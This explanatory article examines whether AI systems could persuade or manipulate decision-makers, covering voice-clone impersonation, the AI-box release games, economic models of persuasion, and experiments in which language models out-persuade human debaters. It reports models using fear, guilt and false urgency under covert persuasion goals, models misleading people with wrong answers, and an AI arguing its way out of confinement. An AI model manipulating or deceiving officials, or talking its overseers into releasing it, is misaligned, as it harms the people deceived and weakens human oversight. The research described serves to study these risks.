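# AI Persuasion and Voice Impersonation: Could a Capable AI Manipulate Decision-Makers?

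## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

AI persuasion is the use of an artificial intelligence system to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Voice impersonation is the use of a copied voice to pose as someone the listener trusts. Both are ways a capable AI might get people to believe or do what they otherwise would not. Decision-makers matter most here because their choices bind others. They include ministers, legislators, senior officials, military commanders and chief executives.

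Suppose that a deputy minister asks a chatbot whether her department should back a new export rule. She argues with it for twenty minutes and ends up supporting the rule, which she had meant to oppose. Now suppose instead that she gets a phone call, and a voice she recognises as the finance minister's tells her to release a file before noon. The caller is a stranger using a program that has copied the finance minister's voice from a recorded speech. The chatbot changed her view of the export rule, whereas the caller needed only to deceive her about who was speaking.

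### Where the worry came from

In the early 2000s, some people proposed keeping an advanced AI in sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers, until the programmers were convinced it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, answered that a mind much better than a human one would persuade the programmers to release it. No such mind existed, so he offered to play the part himself. He did so in private text chats with Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Each "gatekeeper" had to keep talking for at least two hours and could collect a small sum ($10 for Russell, $20 for McFadzean) by refusing to let the AI out, but both let it out.

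Nobody outside those conversations knows how Yudkowsky did it, because the players agreed to keep them secret. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and he later lost two of three further games for higher stakes. The persuader was also a human being, so the games did not test whether a machine could do the same. The protocol he wrote up after the second game bars the gatekeeper from consulting real friends or insisting that the AI convince a committee as well, both of which a minister can do.

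Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, revived the idea on 25 October 2023. He predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces his post, which included no data. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later found that AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders in typed conversation, which supports his prediction on one narrow reading.

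Large language models made such tests possible. A large language model is an AI system that learns from a vast body of text and produces replies in conversation. Developers then give the model further training, called post-training, which shapes how it behaves, such as what it refuses, how it argues and how readily it agrees with the user. A company or a user can steer the finished model without more training by giving it written instructions, called a prompt, before the conversation starts. An instruction to win the other person over to a given view is enough to make a general chatbot try to persuade them.

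### Persuasion, manipulation and impersonation

Persuasion, in the broad sense that experimenters use, means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, whether through sound argument or fraud. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, and that they would object to if they saw how it worked. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one way to manipulate. In a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) also treat deception as a form of manipulation, and manipulation as a form of persuasion. They contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if the case withstands the target's scrutiny. Coercion is separate from persuasion because it forcibly narrows a person's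 choices.

Impersonation means posing as a particular person or office that the target trusts. Everything else in the message may be true. Social engineering means getting people to hand over money, access or information by deceiving them, rather than by breaking into a machine. When it is done by phone call or voice message, it is called vishing, short for "voice phishing". Vishing requires no special technology. For example, a stranger can phone a clerk and claim to be from the bank. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to generate new speech that sounds like them. It lets a caller pose as someone whose voice the target knows, as an impostor did in 2025 with the voice of the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio. A cloned voice used in this way is a deepfake, the general term for AI-generated or AI-altered audio, images or video in which real people appear to say or do things they did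 not.

The Rubio impostor was clearly deceiving people, but the line between persuasion and manipulation is much less settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts of manipulation into three families. Some philosophers define it as influence that bypasses a person's reason, others as trickery, and others as pressure that stops short of coercion. Each definition leaves out cases that most people would call manipulative, or includes cases that seem harmless.

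A briefing can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose an adviser gives a minister five accurate facts in favour of a dam and leaves out the four that count against it. If the adviser works for the dam's builder and says so, the minister expects one side and can ask for the other. If the adviser presents the briefing as a neutral summary, the same five facts mislead her about the balance of the evidence. Every briefing has to leave something out, but that does not justify choosing the omissions in order to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a surgeon who must describe an operation by either its 90% survival rate or its 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate. The encyclopedia compares this to a man on a crowded underground train, who cannot help bumping into other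 passengers but is not therefore entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

Flattery is hard to classify for a different reason. An influential account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defines manipulation as hidden influence, but flattery is often visible. If a chatbot praises an official's draft and then suggests a change of direction, the official may notice the praise and enjoy it anyway. Whether she would object if she saw how it worked depends largely on the official. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen accepts that much everyday charm is manipulation but denies that it is typically bad, since it makes dealings between people easier.

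A legislator might also receive a memo that carries a research fellow's name but was written by a language model. Every fact is correct and the argument is no worse for coming from a model, which suggests rational persuasion. On accounts of manipulation that are based on hidden intentions, more depends on who used the model. If the fellow used it to express his own views in better prose, he has misled the legislator about little more than his writing skill. If a foreign government used it and put the fellow's name on the memo, the government has hidden the fact the legislator would most want when deciding how carefully to check the memo.

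Such cases are common enough that *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) describes the distinction as "hard to sustain in practice", because many conversations contain both sorts of influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also discusses manipulation alongside kinds of persuasion that some people regard as neutral or beneficial. The most workable answer is to look for specific tactics instead of classifying whole conversations. Akbulut and colleagues count how often a model's replies use eight such tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. Others can check that count, but it misses the dam briefing because selective truth is not one of the eight tactics.

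### How an experiment measures persuasion

In their main design, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assigned people to a typed conversation with a persuader, which typically lasted about 14 minutes, and asked them to rate the same policy again afterwards. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject.

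Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every trait, such as age, politics and stubbornness, including traits nobody recorded. Any later difference between them, beyond what chance would produce, therefore comes from the conversation. The control group is needed because ratings drift when people answer the same question twice, and because spending fifteen minutes with a chatbot may itself have effects.

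The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between the people who met the persuader and the control group. If the average rating is 62 after a persuasive chat and 50 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 12 percentage points. If both groups had started at 52, comparing the persuaded group's ratings before and after the chat would give only 10 points, because it would leave out the 2-point drop that occurred in the control group.

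An average shift of 12 points can arise in very different ways. Among ten people, all ten may have moved up by 12 points, two may have moved up by 60 while eight stayed where they were, or six may have risen by 30 while four fell by 15. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of the people who began as opponents of a policy ended up supporting it after talking to an AI. The average is useful to someone who wants to swing an electorate, but it is a weak guide for someone who needs to persuade one particular minister, because it doesn't show how she would respond.

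The choice of control group also changes what the measured effect means. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read information cards that already leaned towards one side, so their comparison shows what a conversation with an AI adds to one-sided reading. Using a neutral chat as the control instead shows the effect of the whole persuasive conversation. Results from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable.

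### Four questions that people run together

The question in the title has four parts, and answering one does not answer the others. They are whether AI can shift opinions, whether it can change what people do, whether it can do either to powerful people, and whether it would do so unprompted or only when a person directs it.

An AI's effect on people's opinions can differ from its effect on their actions, even in a simple test. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models urge UK adults to sign real petitions. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. In the larger of two experiments, the persuasive chat raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points, which means about 20 more signers in every hundred people, not a 20-point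 shift on a scale of agreement.

The versions of the AI that did most to raise support for a petition were no better than the rest at getting signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relation and 0 would be none. With so few combinations, the experiment could have missed a modest link, but a second experiment with eight persuasion strategies found no clear link either. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI may therefore get an official to act without changing her mind, if she was already sympathetic and had not got round to it. An impersonator also needs only her action, because he wants the file released whatever her opinion. Signing a petition takes little effort, though,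 and the participants were being paid to sit through the conversation.

These experiments tested paid volunteers and the general public, so it is harder to draw conclusions about people in power. A minister differs from those participants in her knowledge, her advisers, and the consequences she would face for a wrong decision. Some of these differences may protect her, and others may make her more vulnerable. Average results from volunteers cannot show which, so we need separate evidence about decision-makers.

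Misuse, where a person directs the AI at a target, differs from loss of control, where the AI manipulates people in pursuit of something its developers did not intend. Akbulut and colleagues come part of the way towards testing this distinction. When the prompt told a model to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies in conversations about public policy contained at least one of the eight. When the prompt did not, the figure was 8.8%. In both conditions the researchers had given the model a covert goal of bringing the participant round to one side, so 8.8% is not the rate at which it manipulates of its own accord. In the second condition they had also told it not to deceive. The result shows that a model given the goal of persuading someone will sometimes appeal to fear or guilt without being told to. It does not show where such a goal might come from if nobody supplied it.

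An AI system may also manipulate people without having a goal in any ordinary sense. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concludes that, without an agreed definition or reliable measurements, we cannot rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people even when their designers don't intend it. Altman has come to a similar worry. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, he described a model that talks with the whole world, keeps learning from it, and "subtly convinces you of something" without intending to. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

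## What theories of persuasion predict about decision-makers

There is theory to support both Cowen's view that people are hard to persuade and Altman's worry. Economists have worked out what a persuader can do to a listener who reasons perfectly. Psychologists have studied how real listeners judge a message, including the shortcuts they take. A minister with good staff and too little time partly resembles both kinds of listener.

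### Persuading a perfect reasoner

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked in *Bayesian Persuasion* whether a persuader can change what a listener does when she is fully rational and knows that he is choosing the evidence for his own benefit. In their model, the two start with the same estimate of how likely each state of the world is. The persuader publicly picks a test, which can be as revealing or as vague as he likes, and must report the result truthfully. The listener then revises her estimate by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and does whatever is best for her given the new estimate.

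Their example is a prosecutor facing a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if she thinks the defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty, but the prosecutor wants a conviction every time. With no evidence she acquits everyone, and with a perfect test she convicts only the guilty 30%.

The prosecutor can do better. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, so that the investigation reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, that means all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. When the judge hears "guilty", Bayes' rule gives her:

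P(guilty, given a "guilty" report) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

This just reaches her threshold, so she convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty. Whoever designs the information can therefore sway a listener who always judges the odds correctly. The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She would have been right about 70 defendants if she had acquitted everyone, and she is still right about 70: the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits.

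The method works because Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average 30% across all the defendants. The prosecutor's investigation leaves her 50% sure of guilt for 60 defendants and 0% sure for the other 40. He loses no convictions among those 40, since she would have acquitted them anyway. In general, if a listener starts at probability p and acts only once her belief reaches a higher threshold t, the persuader can get her to act with probability at most p/t. If the judge required 75% certainty, the prosecutor's best investigation would produce 40 convictions, 10 of them of innocent people. A minister can likewise protect herself by demanding more certainty before she acts, though she will then sometimes hold back when she should have acted.

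Selective evidence does not always help the persuader. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a politician picks a policy anywhere on a scale, and a lobbyist wants something between the best policy and a fixed extreme. The lobbyist should fund a study that reveals everything if he gives more weight to the best policy, and no study if he gives more weight to the extreme. A slanted study would gain him nothing with a rational politician. The prosecutor benefits from his slanted investigation because the judge faces a yes-or-no decision, as a minister does when she approves or refuses a licence.

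All of this assumes that the listener knows how the persuader designed the test and that he cannot fake the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this roughly fits prosecutors, whom US law obliges to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and clinical trials, which researchers must register before they enrol anyone. It does not fit the adviser who presents his one-sided dam briefing as neutral, because the minister does not know how he picked his five facts, or a chatbot whose user cannot see its prompt. When the method is hidden, the listener can end up worse off than if she had heard nothing. If the judge trusted an investigation that secretly reported "guilty" for all 100 defendants, she would be right about only 30 of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove, however, that if the listener is rational, no other way of communicating would serve the persuader better than an openly chosen test,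 so the prosecutor cannot win more than 60 convictions.

### Claims that nobody can check

Suppose the prosecutor has no test to show and can only assert that a defendant is guilty. He would say so about all 100 defendants, so the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning messages that take no money or effort to send and that the listener cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such messages convey when the two sides' interests partly overlap. The speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and the most informative report possible becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences grow more alike.

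*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), slides for an MIT course, gives a formula for those ranges, which we can apply to a budget. Suppose a flood agency knows how much a barrier needs to cost, and every figure from £0 to £100 million is equally likely. The minister wants to spend exactly what the barrier needs, but the agency always wants £10 million more. If she believed its figure, it would add £10 million, and if she subtracted £10 million to correct for that, it would add £20 million. She therefore can't rely on an exact figure, but she can rely on a rough report. The agency says "small" if the need is below £30 million and "large" if it is above, and the minister spends the middle of the range, either £15 million or £65 million. When the need is exactly £30 million, the agency would like £40 million, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to shift the boundary. If the agency wanted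 £25 million or more above the need, she couldn't rely on even this rough report.

Most real advice falls somewhere between an unfakeable test and a claim that nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a similar range, from speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie to speakers who can lie freely. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives an example from the middle, in which a central bank sometimes releases its official report and sometimes whatever the country's leader wants, and a firm reading it cannot tell which.

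Suppose the judge knows that the prosecutor overrides 40% of investigations and reports "guilty" in all of those, but she cannot tell which ones. He can still get 60 convictions if the other investigations accuse every guilty defendant and only 2 of the 42 innocent ones. If he overrides half, a "guilty" report is right less than half the time even if the rest are perfectly accurate, so she stops convicting. An adviser can therefore lie quite often and keep his influence, but lose all of it by lying slightly more often. A language model that is usually accurate could likewise give some slanted answers that a rational user would still act on.

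### Rival advisers

When the judge hears "guilty", she is exactly at her threshold for convicting, so a defence lawyer with even slight evidence of innocence could persuade her to acquit. To keep winning convictions, the prosecutor would need a more accurate investigation that left her somewhat above the threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow also note that the judge would benefit from gathering even a little information of her own.

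Cheap talk can also be informative when a decision-maker consults rival advisers. Wolitzky describes two advisers who both know the truth and share a least-preferred outcome, such as the minister cancelling their project. If she will cancel whenever their reports disagree, each does best by telling the truth as long as he expects the other to do so. Wolitzky concedes that such a shared worst outcome may be unrealistic, but a similar argument works if the possible states and actions range widely enough compared with the advisers' biases. The scheme fails if the advisers agree on a lie beforehand. It could also fail without collusion if two departments put their question to the same language model and bring the minister the same slanted answer, because she might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

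### How real listeners judge a message

In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that persuasion takes two routes. People who have both the motive and the ability to think about a message weigh its arguments, so weak arguments persuade them less. People who lack either rely more on cues, such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments. A minister who knows the subject and has her career at stake has good reason to weigh the arguments, but she may rely on cues when she has thirty submissions to clear before midnight. A message full of facts could persuade people by either route, which makes it harder to explain why AI systems that make more checkable claims tend to be more persuasive.

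Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, thinks people are much harder to persuade than most scholars suppose. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that communication can persist only if it benefits both sides on average, because listeners whom it regularly harmed would have evolved to stop listening. People therefore check whether a message fits what they already know, whether its arguments are good, and whether the speaker is well informed and means well. Mercier points to the long record of propaganda, advertising and election campaigns that changed few minds, and concludes that people reject too much of what they are told.

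Mercier said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he did not know much about language models but was not worried about them making public debate worse. His own theory gives more cause for concern. He also said in the interview that people are sceptical of mass media partly because they cannot exchange arguments with whoever is trying to convince them, and that strong arguments produce the most dramatic changes of mind. A chatbot can answer every objection as it comes up. Vigilance should protect a deputy minister from a bad argument for an export rule but may not protect her from a good one built on selected facts, just as the judge in the prosecutor example is as vigilant about the odds as anyone could be and still convicts 30 innocent people.

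The reply that matters most for impersonation is *Book Review*, from the blog Traditions of Conflict, which uses Mercier's own stories against him. A man once got 20 euros from Mercier by claiming to be a hospital doctor who had lost his wallet. Around 1850 Samuel Thompson, the first person called a "con man", posed as an old acquaintance and persuaded people to trust him with their watches. Mercier accepts that once the target believes in the false identity, the rest follows logically, and that it is awkward to call someone a fraud to his face. The reviewer concludes that deception must be more common than Mercier allows, because anyone willing to exploit such social conventions can profit from them. The stories do not establish that, since nobody counted how often such attempts failed. They do show that vigilance is weakest once the target has accepted a false identity. If she already believes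 the impostor is her colleague, checking whether he is competent and well-meaning helps him. In the cheap-talk model, a listener believes a speaker who shares her interests, so an impostor can gain her belief by posing as such a speaker.

The reviewer also objects that humans did not evolve among constant messages from competing strangers. Mercier agreed with 80,000 Hours that the modern environment is very different, but he thinks the damage is limited and that people more often go wrong by rejecting accurate information.

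### Trying the theory on language models

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) based a test on Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion. One language model argued for a claim, and another played a rational listener. The claims came from four collections of arguments, including debates on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The listener rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7, and Cheng and You measured how much the rating rose after either one message or three rounds.

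DeepSeek-R1, the best persuader Cheng and You tried, raised the listener's rating by 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 over three rounds. GPT-4o raised it by 0.06 and 0.62. Newer models have since overtaken both. Cheng and You also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the listener's rating rose. Training raised its three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38, still less than a third of DeepSeek-R1's. With Mistral-7B, a listener it had not trained on, its gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67, so some of what it learned applied beyond the listener it trained on.

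The choice of listener mattered as much as the choice of persuader. Even before training, the small model moved Mistral-7B further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B, the listener in most of the tests. We can't infer from these gains how far a person would move unless we know which listener, if any, people resemble. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read transcripts and judge whether the listener had changed its mind reasonably, but didn't try to persuade them of anything. For the third round, they judged that the listener had moved in a reasonable direction 85% of the time.

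The set-up also departs from the theory in a way that favours the persuader. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Here the listener had only the prompt's assurance that the persuader uses information objectively, and the persuader's own prompt did not require it to tell the truth. In one printed exchange, the persuader claims that seat-belt fines raise billions a year, and the listener starts to agree without checking.

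### Where the theories disagree

The theories differ most clearly in what they predict when an official learns that an AI is arguing for an interested party. If cheap talk is the better model, claims she cannot check should lose most of their influence on her. Under Bayesian persuasion, evidence she can verify should remain persuasive even though she knows who selected it. To distinguish between the theories, researchers could tell half the participants in an experiment whom the AI is working for and vary whether participants can check its claims.

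Bayesian persuasion also predicts who is worth targeting. The prosecutor gains most from a judge who starts just below her threshold for convicting, and nothing from one who would convict anyway. Cheng and You found a roughly similar pattern, with larger gains when the listener began with medium to high confidence in the claim. The best target would then be an official who is nearly ready to approve something, since she might need only a little persuasion.

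Mercier's theory and Petty and Cacioppo's two-route account make different predictions about officials under time pressure. If Mercier is right, false and poorly argued claims should fail to persuade officials who know the subject, even when they are short of time. The two-route account implies that impressive credentials or a long list of points would sway the same officials more easily as their time ran out. An experiment could test both predictions by giving officials good and bad arguments, with and without a deadline.

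## Experiments that pit AI against human persuaders

Lobbyists can already be hired to sway ministers, so it matters whether AI would be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with experienced persuaders, including competitive debaters and professional fundraisers. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, supported by the UK government's AI Security Institute, and analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. AI working at full speed was more persuasive than every group of humans they tested. When they followed up with participants months later, most of the effect had gone.

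### The people the AI had to beat

In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policies. The website randomly assigned them on arrival to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a neutral control chat. The human persuaders were waiting online, so their conversations were live. Each conversation lasted at most ten turns, and participants could leave after the second. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. They also did not ask participants to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have affected later ones.

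The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since appeared, and these results cannot show whether they are more persuasive. In the policy experiments, the models were prompted to persuade by giving information, the approach that stood out in an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people, as The Decoder reported.

The easiest human opponents were 132 ordinary people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Another 87 had won through a four-round persuasion tournament, where their only feedback was whether they had advanced. The 56 debaters had world championship experience, and each held about five practice conversations with real participants before the experiment. The 19 canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.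 They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. Depending on the group, the experts could also choose their issues, research them beforehand and compete for cash bonuses of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | Ordinary Prolific users | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople (87) | Winners of a four-round tournament | 5.6 |
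| Elite debaters (56) | World championship debaters with about 1.5 hours of practice | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters (43) | Debaters who had also trained against the AI | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | Years of fundraising, issues a week in advance | 5.9 |

The canvassers were persuasive, raising support for a policy by 6.9 points compared with the control group, but AI raised it by 5.9 points more than they did. AI won over 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy, while the canvassers and the other groups of human persuaders each won over between 24% and 34%.

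The groups did not beat the AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual debater who did. They estimated that people within each group differed little in skill, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. But each debater held only about 18 conversations on average, too few to measure one person's skill precisely.

The coached debaters had a tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The tool may have helped a little. An analysis that compares each group only with the AI conversations from its own experiment puts the AI 6.0 points ahead of the uncoached debaters and 4.1 ahead of the coached ones. But the two groups took part in different experiments, so coaching may not be the reason for the difference.

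### Slowing the AI down

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To find out how much length and speed mattered, the researchers made some of the AI persuaders write shorter messages and wait before replying.

Delaying a reply is easy, but language models follow instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

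next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of its planned conversations it has completed. Suppose the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring its final average down to 51. In practice, the slowed AI averaged 55 words per message and a delay of 92 seconds, both close to the debaters' averages.

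At that length and speed, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points. In the same experiment, the AI at full speed was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed version. Its advantage over these debaters therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available, rather than from better wording at the same length.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text matters because it contains more factual claims. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Slowing the AI also lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, and their ratings of how well it understood them by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the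 researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

This evidence is weaker than the result for the slowed AI, because nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make more or fewer claims. The slowed AI differed in length, speed and number of claims at once. The data also don't show why more claims would persuade. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument the person cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, which would be Petty and Cacioppo's second route.

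Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants seemed largely unable to tell them apart. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This counts against Mercier's theory, at least on subjects people don't know well.

In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and careful listening than on information. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on information, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

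The chat program also slowed human persuaders down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop them from using AI-written text, and persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A lobbyist with a prepared brief faces neither restriction and could paste in several pages of facts as quickly as a chatbot can write them, so AI's lead over her might be smaller.

### Asking for money

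The petition experiments had found no clear link between changing opinions and getting people to act, so AI's lead on opinions might not carry over to actions. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested donations in the fourth experiment. Eighteen canvassers from the firm AppcoUK competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers knew the cause well, as their firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

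Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. The researchers told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, an approach that had worked well in the petition experiments. Compared with the control group, people gave an average of 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The AI's lead was 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average.

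Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 statements about how it had tried to persuade them, including whether it had helped them plan how to give. These ratings may mostly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. The donation is stronger evidence, but it was small and came from money the researchers had just provided. The canvassers also had to type, so they lost any advantage they normally get from their voice and presence.

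### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated the same policies again, half of them at least ten months after their conversation. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The human effect was too small to distinguish from zero. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger, with an interval of 0.5 to 2.4.

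The participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it participants donated. Unlike the original experiments, the follow-up was not preregistered, meaning the researchers had not published their plan for it in advance.

Some of the effect on opinions lasted, which suggests that participants had not merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. The results also run against the two-route theory's prediction that opinions formed with little thought fade faster. The AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less time to think of objections, yet the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did.

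How much the fading matters depends on when the target has to act. If a campaign persuades voters in January, little of the effect will remain by an election in November. But a minister who approves a licence on the afternoon of the conversation has done what the persuader wanted, even if she later changes her mind back. The follow-up measured opinions only once, so it cannot show whether the effect lasted for days or months before it faded. It also cannot show whether weekly conversations with the same AI would sustain or strengthen the effect.

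### Why earlier studies found little difference

Before these experiments, two meta-analyses had found little overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and covered many kinds of AI, such as virtual assistants and robot journalists. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covered only language models and combined seven studies with 17,422 participants.

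To compare studies that used different scales, they converted each result into Hedges' g:

g = (average for AI − average for humans) / standard deviation

The combined g, which includes a small correction for sample size, was 0.02, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If opinions on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, a g of 0.02 would be a half-point lead for AI, and the top of the interval would be a lead of 2.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found leads of 4.1 to 8.2 points, so the two results conflict.

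Although the average was near zero, AI did better than humans in some settings and worse in others. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about three quarters of the variation in results came from real differences between the studies and the rest from chance.

The models in the review were also older. The search for studies ended on 22 May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are several generations behind the models that faced the debaters. In all five, participants read one short message and could not reply, so the AI had no chance to answer objections or keep adding facts. Across the review, seven results came from single messages and five from conversations. In one study of vaccination messages, people rated how effective the messages seemed rather than reporting their own views.

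The review does not establish that AI has become more persuasive. When Hölbling and colleagues examined one factor at a time, newer models did not do significantly better than older ones, and conversations did not do significantly better than single messages. When they considered model, format and subject together, conversations did much better than single messages, but GPT-4 did better than Claude models and worse than GPT-3 models. They warn that 12 results are too few for such a complicated analysis. All the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 results came from single messages and all the Claude results from conversations, so the effects of model age and format are hard to separate.

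The experiment that slowed the AI down is better evidence that format matters. The same models that beat coached debaters at full speed only drew with them when limited to short, slow messages. Many of the earlier studies had restricted the AI in a similar way. Two of the seven studies show in more detail how much the results depended on the set-up.

### Two earlier contests

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people in the United States take part in ten-minute debates on subjects such as school uniforms. Each participant argued for an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

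With those personal facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would agree more with the opposing side by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent who lacked them. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A participant with a 50% chance of reaching some level of agreement after debating a human (odds of 1 to 1) would have about a 64% chance after debating GPT-4 (odds of 1.812 to 1). Without the personal facts, GPT-4's estimated advantage was 21.9%, but the interval ran from −16.2% to 77.3%, so it may have had no advantage. Human debaters who received personal facts did no better than those who did not.

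Salvi and colleagues also initially reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal facts than without them, which suggested that personalisation was responsible. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that result because of a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the experiment does not establish whether the facts helped.

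GPT-4 wrote less than its human opponents because its prompt limited it to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. That may be why it had no clear lead without the personal facts, just as the slowed AI had no clear lead over the coached debaters. But GPT-4 beat humans when it had those facts, so writing more text may not be the only way for an AI to win.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave participants a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. The most accurate could win £10. Each participant's partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for persuading them. For each question, the partner received secret instructions from the software to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

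People who took the quiz alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. When the partner argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, it fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human. Across both conditions, people followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and human advice 59.9% of the time. Claude's advantage in misleading people was more robust than its advantage in helping them, which was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues excluded the easiest questions.

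They then tested a second model, DeepSeek v3, which did better than humans only when it argued for wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because the human persuaders came from the first experiment, so participants weren't randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human.

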